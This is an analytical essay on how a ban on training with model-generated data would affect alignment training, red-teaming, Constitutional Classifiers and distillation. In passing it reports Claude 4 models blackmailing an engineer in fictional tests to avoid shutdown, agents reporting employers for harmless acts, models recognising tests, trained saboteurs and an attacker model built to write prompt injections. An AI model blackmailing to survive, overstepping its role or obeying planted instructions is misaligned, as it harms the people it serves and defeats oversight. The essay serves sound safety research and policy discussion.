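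The labelling costs are 2023 estimates based on GPT-4's list price and Google's rates for human annotation, and they exclude the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. By these estimates, AI labels were about eleven times cheaper than human ones. The 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would have cost about $122,000 with human labels at $0.67 each, and $11,000 with AI labels. A large developer could easily afford either sum. If models contributed only comparisons, a ban on AI feedback would be a minor problem for such a company and a serious one only for universities and small firms.

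AI feedback is now used for more than comparing pairs of answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, developers also have models grade rollouts against rubrics, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer that a program could check. This grading happens during training, on fresh rollouts, so human graders would have to work as fast as the model produces them.

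### What developers do now

Newer methods still use a written set of values, but models produce even more of the training material. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning, the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It adds the relevant part of its safety policy to a prompt and has the model reason about the policy and answer. A reward model, also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy text and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

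In one example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take untraceable payments so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the request, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. People wrote the policy, but OpenAI says the process needs no human-labelled answers. Under the ban, the company could still put the policy in front of every prompt when it runs the model, since running isn't training, but it couldn't train the model on the resulting reasoning.

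*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) suggests that prompting is a weaker substitute. The team wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personalities and trained three small open models to adopt them. For each prompt, a larger teacher model answered with the statements in view and the student answered without them. The students then trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which made the teacher's answer more likely and the student's less likely, without a separate reward model. Next, each student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained on those as well. The trained personalities held up better under hostile prompting than those produced by instructions alone.

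Maiya and colleagues cite research on subliminal learning, the transfer of traits between models with the same base, as a reason for training a model on its own text. This effect could justify a ban, but they use it to give a model a good character. It also works for bad characters, and one of the 11 characters was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Claude uses this text to produce most of the kinds of data needed to train later versions on it: documents that teach the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. People wrote the constitution with comments from earlier Claude models. The sample ban would still allow training on the constitution itself, provided none of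 its wording came from those models.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe using such data to reduce one kind of misconduct. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models working as company agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, attributed this mainly to safety training data that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They first trained a model on about 10,000 generated scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3%.

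A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked at least as well. Claude drafted the questions from sections of the constitution, improved them, answered them, and rewrote each answer while referring to the relevant section. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice cut misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewriting. In other experiments, Claude-written documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic is assessing its own product with a limited set of tests, but it has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

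*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in open models. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen models on generated documents about a set of values, then on conversations that put those values into practice. Misconduct in tests like those above fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. With fine-tuning on answers with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment, misconduct was 48% and 14%, although with enough examples this method caught up in the second model. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a method without the documents. The researchers mixed a small share of synthetic conversations that test honesty, openness to correction and similar traits into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of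 53 alignment benchmarks than a model given the same amount of training without those conversations.

Other studies found much less benefit from the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from 2026, reports on a model about the size of o4-mini that was trained on 340 million tokens of generated stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems. After further training in reasoning, it did no better in realistic agent tasks than a model trained without the documents, or even one trained on stories about AI systems behaving badly. The stories concerned AI in general, and the experiment deliberately left out safety training, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's results outright.

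*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented shipping office in which a model must choose a crew, either by a charter of fair rules or for profit. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, the model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. Changing 164 of those examples to favour profit reduced the figure to 13%, although the model could still recite the charter and its answers expressed a preference for it. The documents were also only partly effective for rules that no fine-tuning example had demonstrated, raising compliance from 19% to 53% in one model.

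If the sceptical results hold up, losing synthetic documents would do fairly little harm to alignment, and most of the damage from a ban would come from losing rollouts and generated examples.

### Could people do the work?

A supporter of the ban can reply that people could write the demonstrations, revise the bad answers and compare the results, and for much of this work that is right. Suppose a capable writer produces 500 finished words an hour for $50. The 3 million tokens of ethical advice that worked well for Anthropic are about 2.25 million words, which would take 4,500 hours to write and cost $225,000. The 41 million tokens of documents that Li and colleagues used would cost about $3 million, and OpenAI's 340 million tokens would cost about $25 million and take nearly 300 working years. At five minutes each, the revisions in Constitutional AI would cost another $3 million. These rough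 guesses suggest that a leading developer could afford a human-written alignment set, although Maiya and colleagues, who gave away 33 trained models and all their data, could not have afforded one.

For general fine-tuning, by contrast, people would need some 900 working years to produce the 9.5 million conversations that *K2-Horizon* describes, even at ten minutes each.

Human writing might also be better. Baines and colleagues found that a handful of examples can outweigh a mass of documents, so a few thousand very good ones might be worth paying for. Bai and colleagues expected that a small number of excellent human demonstrations could improve their method. But if a few examples can have that much influence, a few careless writers could do real harm. A developer would also have to make sure that writers paid by the piece didn't use a chatbot.

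Paying people to write answers can't replace rollouts, however, because a human answer isn't the model's own attempt. Lee and colleagues' work on summarization gives some idea of the loss. Their starting model was trained on human-written summaries, which the sample ban allows. Raters preferred the model's summaries after RLHF to its earlier ones 73% of the time, or 61% after the correction for length. They also preferred them to the human summaries 80% of the time. Reddit users had written those about their own posts, and professional writers would have set a higher standard, but the example shows that a model can surpass the people it learned from once somebody judges its own attempts.

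A developer could recover some of this lawfully. People could write a good and a bad answer to each prompt, and the developer could train the model on the pairs by direct preference optimisation. But the writers would have to guess at the model's mistakes and might miss ones it really makes. The developer could also train a reward model on human-written pairs, have the finished model write ten answers to every question, and show the user only the one with the highest score. Choosing among answers changes no weights, so the ban doesn't apply. But each reply would take about ten times as much computing, and the reward model would have to score model-written text after training only on human writing.

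A ban would also slow alignment work. Kutasov and colleagues reached their best data set by trying many versions and removing one step at a time to see what helped. A model can produce a new version quickly, whereas a team of writers would need weeks or months. Human labels also go out of date when the aim changes, as happened when Bai and colleagues decided that evasive answers were bad after all. With AI feedback, the developer rewrites a principle and runs the comparisons again. Safety failures often come to light late in a model's development, as the blackmail did at Anthropic, so slower repairs could lead a developer to release a model with a known fault. A supporter of the ban would say that the developer should delay the release.

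Neither human nor AI labellers are clearly more consistent. People who compared summaries agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, according to an earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite, and the best AI labeller agreed with people 78% of the time. But human errors are partly random and tend to cancel out with enough labels, whereas a model makes the same mistake every time. The smallest labeller in Lee and colleagues' study picked the same position in 56% of pairs even after they swapped the two answers, usually the second position. They corrected this by asking twice, in both orders, and averaging. A bias that nobody looked for would pass into the trained model. The statistical review treats this as the central problem of AI feedback and describes work that combines plentiful AI labels with a smaller set of careful human ones, but the ban would rule out that combination too.

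The hardest cases are tasks whose answers people can't judge well. A rater can tell whether a reply about bleach is safe, but few can tell whether a long proof is sound or a large program has a hidden security flaw, and those who can't may reward whatever looks convincing. Bai and colleagues developed their method partly for this situation, in the hope that models could help people supervise other models as capable as themselves. They said the supervising model would have to keep up with the one it supervises and share the developer's aims. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model shares those aims, which gives supporters of a ban a fair objection to AI feedback. But people working alone still can't judge these answers well. The natural compromise is for a model to point out possible flaws and a person to decide, but the person's verdict could still count as data generated "in part" by a model,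 depending on how the law defines data.

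## Red-team generation and safety classifiers under a ban

To train a model to refuse harmful requests, developers first need to find the ones it wrongly answers. They call this search red-teaming, and people once did all of it by hand. Models now write many of the attacks, and many of the examples used to train a model or a separate filter to resist them. Under the sample ban, a developer could still attack a model with generated prompts but couldn't train on the results.

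### Attacks written by a model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set out the basic design, in which one model writes test questions, the model under test answers them, and a classifier scores each answer for offensiveness. The researchers prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, with the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it write the list. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%, from a chatbot built on the same model. Only about 2% of the questions were offensive themselves, so an ordinary user could have triggered many of these failures by accident. The chatbot also repeated at least 13 consecutive words of its training data in 1,709 replies.

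The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the questioner more provocative. This raised the rate of offensive replies to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because training had converged on one successful theme. With a stronger penalty for straying from its starting point, the questioner produced questions about as difficult and varied as 2,598 written by paid human adversaries. The two sets of questions exposed different faults. Of the 100 phrases most associated with the chatbot's offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human data set.

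The ban would allow the first experiment, in which the questioner only received a prompt, but forbid the second, in which it trained on its own questions. It would also forbid training the classifier, because chatbots wrote part of the conversations with people that it learned from.

A classifier's mistakes can make automated attacks look more successful than they are. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), no human participant drew a reply that the classifier rated more likely toxic than not. But the classifier rated one of the automated method's listed successes 98.7% likely to be toxic, even though the reply politely said that cats can't be friends with humans because cats aren't sentient.

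OpenAI has put far more effort into training attackers. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find faults in a browser agent before criminals do. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page, email or file to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker model to write prompt injections. The attacker started from GPT-5.5 and practised against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. In each round it could change one thing the defender was about to read, and could test drafts on the defender first. It earned a reward if the defender obeyed the planted instruction, but nothing if it had altered something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earned a reward for ignoring the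 instruction and finishing its task. The whole run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Practice explains part of the gap, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans with a single attempt and far better when it could try attacks on the defender first. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

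Other projects use similar loops. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds an evaluator that learns from the attacks and the replies. The ban would forbid training any of these models.

### Automated audits

Some faults appear only over a long conversation. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing a model's conduct in invented situations. A researcher describes a scenario in plain language, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults. In the first trial, which covered 14 models and 111 scenarios, models working as company agents sometimes tried to report their employer for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

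By January 2026 the tool had 181 scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). Capable models often recognise a test and may behave better because of it, and this problem was growing. More realistic scenarios and a model that checked the auditor's messages for realism roughly halved how often Claude models said they were being tested. This figure would not capture cases where a model recognises the test without mentioning it.

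*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their aims, so this was a fairly easy test.

Audits of this kind don't change any weights, so the ban wouldn't apply to them directly. It would still affect them, because developers would have to train future auditor models without model-generated data.

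### Finding a fault and training it away

Suppose an attacker model disguises a request for a poisonous mixture of cleaning products, and the model under test supplies the recipe. The developer can pair the attack with a refusal, which may itself be written by a model, and fine-tune on the pair. Or it can use the attack as a prompt in reinforcement learning and reward responses that refuse. Either way, it also needs similar but harmless requests, such as a question about which products not to mix, because a model trained only on refusals may start refusing harmless requests too.

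OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks. To check that the model had learned more than the examples, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out whole types of task, including coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and as many as 89% in one. It also resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition and that the researchers had collected, apart from one success that they attributed to a grading error. This is good evidence that generated attacks can prepare a model for human ones, although the competitors couldn't adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

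Under the sample ban, OpenAI could have run the attacks but not trained on them. Some repairs would remain lawful. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which a developer could delete before training the next model. They also suggest blocking certain phrases and rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions. But the ban would forbid another of their proposals, training the model to make a bad answer less likely, because that requires using the bad answer as training data. A person could also read the failed conversation and write a new prompt and refusal, but a court would then have to decide whether a model had generated that example "in part", since the model supplied the idea but none of the words.

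A developer could also train many versions of a model on human data, attack them all with generated prompts and release the most resistant. The prompts would influence which model was released without being used to train it. This loophole is small, because choosing one version out of a thousand conveys at most $\log_2 1000$, or about ten, bits of information, whereas training on a thousand failures can teach a model far more. Carelessness may be a bigger problem than evasion. Anthropic warns that tests can end up in the training sets of new models, and under the ban a developer who scraped published Petri transcripts into a training set would be breaking the law.

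A legislature could remove the distinction between training and testing by defining "train" to include testing, as California's training-data disclosure law does. In a ban, that definition would stop developers from using generated prompts even to look for faults. It would threaten work such as OpenAI's automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. It might also cover outside testers such as Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over the testing tool Petri in May (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Under a definition that excludes testing, a developer that finds a fault it can't train away can at least delay the release.

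### Constitutional Classifiers

Training a model on successful attacks doesn't always work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that this training didn't generalize reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code, so they built filters around the model. One checks the user's question, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off.

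The filters learn from a constitution, here a list of harmful topics, such as scaling up production of restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as the properties of household chemicals. A helpful model with no safety training writes questions on every topic, along with harmful and harmless answers, and a second model removes accidental refusals. Models then paraphrase the examples, translate them and rework them with known attack techniques. The researchers add harmless text collected from contractors and fine-tune a Claude model on the mixture.

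For an answer of $T$ tokens, let $y$ be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and let $p_t$ be the filter's estimate, after $t$ tokens, that it is harmful. The main part of the training loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

The filter learns to predict from an answer's opening whether the rest will be harmful. For the generated examples, the synthetic pipeline produces both the text the filter reads and the label $y$, so the ban would remove both.

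Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, no submitted attack got answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, too much to be usable as a product.

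An improved version of the classifiers, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It still handled advanced science poorly, blocking 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak in the first generation.

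The next generation of classifiers evaluates the question and answer together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first reduced the computation needed by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. Their first system below is a newer implementation of the 2025 design.

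| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious failures found per million attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The failure rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the differences between the last three systems could be due to chance. The fall in cost is much clearer. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of attacks.

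A developer under the ban could fall back on prompting an ordinary model to act as a filter, which requires no further training. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in one version with 32 examples in the prompt. Their trained filters stopped more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests, even though they used a smaller model. They also cost less to run. In another test, the researchers removed the generated harmless examples from the training data but kept a fixed pool of other harmless text. Filters trained with the generated examples were over 40% more robust. The pool wasn't designed to supply harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, so people might close some of that gap by writing them.

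### Is a filter a banned model?

The sample ban covers these filters because its clause applies to any AI model, and they are fine-tuned language models. The clause doesn't mention chatbots, though the sponsor might reply that the law is aimed at them. The 2025 question filter also classifies questions by predicting the next word, as chatbots do.

The probe is a harder case. At each token it computes $\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$, where $a$ is a list of numbers describing the guarded model's internal activity, $w$ and $b$ are set during training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. On an open model such as Google's Gemma 3 27B, $w$ would contain about 188,000 numbers, so a court might decide that the probe is too simple to be an AI model. If the probe does count as one, using human-written examples wouldn't make it lawful, because it would still train on $a$, which an AI model generates.

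The answer filter has a similar problem. It judges text that a model wrote, so the most useful training examples are real model answers labeled by people, which the ban also forbids. A developer could train the filter on human imitations of bad answers, but the filter would then have to judge a kind of text it had never seen in training.

Most of the reasons for a ban hardly apply to a filter, because it produces no text that could pollute the web or become training data for its successor. A legislature could exempt models that only approve or block text. It would need to word the exemption carefully, because a reward model also only scores text, and developers use those scores to train other models.

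### People as attackers and writers

Developers can afford human attackers, at least for testing. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the first bounty programme, or about $20 for each of an estimated 4,720 hours, and received 113 reports of attacks. Those reports are enough to expose weaknesses but far too few to train a filter. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released a larger set of 38,961 attacks. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions. People could write that many attacks for about $830,000, at five minutes each and $20 an hour. A large developer could pay that, but the work would take more than 40,000 hours, and some of the attacks would be out of date by the time the writers finished. OpenAI says that human exercises can't supply the volume and variety that training needs.

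Covering more languages would add to the cost. Anthropic's pipeline uses a model to translate its examples, and those translations are also model-generated data. If the attacks in the 2022 set averaged 50 words, human translation into 20 languages at ten cents a word would cost about $3.9 million. The result might be better, because native speakers would know slang and pretexts that machine translation misses. For smaller languages, it would be hard to find enough translators willing to handle the material.

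The work can also harm the people who do it. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm so that OpenAI could build a filter. Workers the magazine interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Somebody should still check samples of generated data, but under the ban people would have to write the disturbing examples as well as label them. Better pay, shorter shifts and counselling would reduce the harm, but the material would still be disturbing.

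A filter that recognises instructions for a chemical weapon needs examples of such instructions, and under the ban a developer would have to hire chemists to write them. Generating them with a model is also dangerous, because the developer must keep a model that will answer anything, and a thief could use it for much more than producing examples. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models for a similar reason. A ban would discourage companies from building such models, which is a point in its favour, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using the ones that already exist.

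## Distillation under a ban

The strongest models are too large to run on a phone or to check every message on a busy website. Developers use distillation to pass a large model's abilities, and sometimes its refusals, to smaller models that can do this work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives some ordinary examples. Black Forest Labs distilled its own image generator into smaller versions, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. The sample ban makes no exception for distillation that teaches a smaller model to refuse requests.

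### What passes from teacher to student

Suppose a model has to complete "Never mix bleach with", and only three words are possible: ammonia, vinegar and water. The network gives each word $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. If the teacher's scores are 6, 4 and 0, its probabilities at $T=1$ are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. At $T=2$ they are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The probabilities at $T=2$ show more clearly that the teacher scores vinegar, which also releases a poisonous gas when mixed with bleach, much higher than water.

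Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on softened probabilities like these. Their loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \lambda\big(-\log q_c^{(T=1)}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $c$ is the correct answer, and $\lambda$ is a small weight. The factor $T^2$ offsets the weaker training signal that softening produces.

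A student that scores ammonia at 2 and both vinegar and water at 0 gives them probabilities of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212 at $T=2$. The first part of the loss is $4 \times 0.846 = 3.38$, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the second part adds 0.02. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would have a first part of 2.86, because the teacher spreads its probability across several answers. The slope of the first part with respect to each score is $T(q_i-p_i)$, or −0.26, −0.10 and +0.35. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises ammonia and vinegar and lowers water. Training on a human label of only "ammonia" would lower vinegar and water equally.

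In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network misread 67 handwritten digits in a standard test. A smaller network misread 146 when trained only on the correct labels, but 74 when it also learned from the large network's softened probabilities. The smaller network had no other protection against overfitting, so better ordinary training might have closed some of the gap. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted a single number in that network, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for other digits had conveyed what a 3 looks like, which nobody could have learned by inspecting the training images.

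*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that "distillation" traditionally often meant training on a teacher's probabilities, but now also covers training on its answers and using it as a judge. These differences matter under the sample ban.

Training on a teacher's text is supervised fine-tuning and requires only access to the teacher's answers. The ban clearly forbids this.

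A student model can train on text written entirely by humans, with the teacher model supplying only a probability for each possible next word. This requires access to the teacher's internals or a provider that reveals the probabilities. If a court reads "data" to mean documents, this method remains lawful.

A teacher can also score text that the student wrote. It may grade a whole answer, or give its own probabilities $p_T$ at each word, which the student's probabilities $p_S$ then move towards. Developers often minimise the reverse divergence:

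$$\sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next word $v$. It heavily penalises a student for giving probability to words that are very unlikely under the teacher. In the example at $T=1$, "water" adds 0.41 to this sum but almost nothing to the forward version, which swaps the two models. The ban forbids this training even on the narrow reading of "data", because a model wrote the text.

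CNAS also counts data cleaning as distillation when a stronger model filters errors and junk out of a training set. If people wrote all the remaining pages, the sample ban probably doesn't apply, although the stronger model's choices still influence the student model.

### Teaching small models to refuse

Small models are easier to trick than large ones. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to reason about safety rules. They used the same method as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, but with a separate teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The teacher wrote reasoning and answers for 10,000 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, removed harmful answers.

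This made the students reason about everything, even harmless questions. The researchers therefore looked for disguised attacks that had fooled the original students and selected 1,500 of them. They trained the students to reason about these but to answer 2,750 ordinary or plainly harmful requests directly. The results for the smallest student were:

| Added training | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Score on a general knowledge test | Average tokens per answer on a common-sense test |
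|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 58.1% | 29 |
| Direct refusals | 23.3% | 57.5% | 30 |
| Reasoning about every request | 11.7% | 57.4% | 317 |
| Reasoning only about disguised attacks | 6.9% | 57.7% | 31 |

Llama Guard also judged the attacks, so the students may have partly learned to satisfy that classifier. The ban would forbid all three kinds of added training, because the direct refusals also came from a model.

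A more capable teacher doesn't always train a better student. Shi and colleagues found that larger reasoning models were worse at teaching the smallest student tested, perhaps because it couldn't follow their reasoning, while a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested more combinations of teacher and student and found no simple relation between a teacher's size and its students' safety. Weak teachers did harm students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its measured ability after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

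A model can also be its own teacher. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Adding that direction to the model's activity produced a teacher that refused everything. The student, an unaltered copy of the model, answered 100 harmful prompts eight times each, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's for only 50 tokens typical of refusals. The average success rate of harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, whose general ability stayed about the same, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama 3 8B.

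Under the ban, a developer could still add the refusal direction every time the model runs, but the model would then refuse every request and be useless. Distillation lets the student refuse selectively.

### Cheap filters

Distillation can also make a safety filter small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, which took roughly eight hours on a modest graphics card. They trained much smaller student models on these labels and tested them on separately labelled prompts. A student with half a billion parameters blocked 70.8% of harmful prompts and 3.8% of harmless ones, compared with 73.6% and 4.8% for Llama Guard, the teacher. A student with 66 million parameters blocked 77.1%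 of harmful prompts, but also 10.3% of harmless ones. This smaller student took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop processor, where models like the teacher take seconds.

None of these filters is good enough to rely on alone, since even the best missed more than a fifth of the harmful prompts. The students also depended on the teacher's judgment, which was unreliable in some areas. For example, the teacher often failed to flag personal information, so the researchers corrected 1,711 labels.

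People could take over this job more easily than most others. At 30 seconds a prompt and $20 an hour, labelling 97,000 prompts would cost about $16,000. Having ten people label each prompt would cost ten times as much, but the share who chose each label would give the student rough probabilities to learn from. The developer would also have to remove any prompts that a model wrote, including the set of synthetic personal information.

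*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests whether a probe trained on Llama Guard's labels can monitor models from other families. Like the probe in Anthropic's filters, this probe might be unlawful even if humans supplied the labels.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a trained model, which is called unlearning. The usual methods fine-tune the model until it no longer gives useful answers on that subject. But the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can soon restore those answers.

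Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using Korean as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean again, it relearned the language far faster than the English-only model learned it. A student model that started from random weights and imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

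A developer with a dangerous model has no clean version to distil, so the researchers first used ordinary unlearning to suppress the model's Korean, then distilled the suppressed model into a new network with random weights. This again made relearning much slower. The student learned the teacher's behaviour but not its suppressed ability, which fits the finding that subliminal learning works mainly between models with the same starting weights.

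Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the noise's strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. The damaged copy then recovers by learning from the suppressed model. A larger $\alpha$ makes the forgetting more durable, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60–80% of the compute, and required the developer to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

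These experiments used small models and artificial tasks. In a more realistic test, the researchers removed knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The removal became more durable, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

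The repair stage can use only human-written text, so whether it is legal under the sample ban depends on whether the teacher's probabilities count as data. If they do, the developer can instead filter the original data and retrain, which takes about 1.25 to 1.7 times the computation. The developer would also need to find the dangerous material among trillions of tokens. It could lawfully use a filter trained on human-written examples, but any dangerous material the filter missed would remain in the model.

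### When safeguards don't survive

Distillation can also make a student less safe, even when the lessons consist of refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected OpenAI's o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three open models on them. On a separate set of prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time. All three students did worse than before, although the change in Llama could be due to chance:

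| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

About a third of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions of borderline-safe topics, such as controversial history. The students apparently learned to engage with risky requests without learning where to stop. Removing these answers made two of the students safer than they were originally, but all three still lost some mathematical ability.

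Training on material unrelated to safety can also make a model less safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human-written answers to harmless instructions and also trained them to match the output probabilities of a larger model from the same family. With the usual chat formatting, a small Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 12% to 40% on one test, and Gemma's rose from 16% to 51% on another. Plain formatting limited these rates to 30% and 19%, respectively.

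This is a weaker argument for a ban than it looks, because Gemma and Qwen did about as badly when the researchers fine-tuned them on the same human answers without a teacher. Gemma's rate rose to 53%, slightly higher than with distillation. Only Llama did much better without the teacher, at 23%. The sample ban would allow this fine-tuning, so it would leave much of the problem in place.

Some safeguards can survive distillation while others weaken. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On harmless prompts, 10.5% of the distilled models' answers contained stereotypes, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models, and toxic answers were slightly more common. But in one test of attempts to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary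 models, so a developer who tested only for privacy would have thought the distilled models safer.

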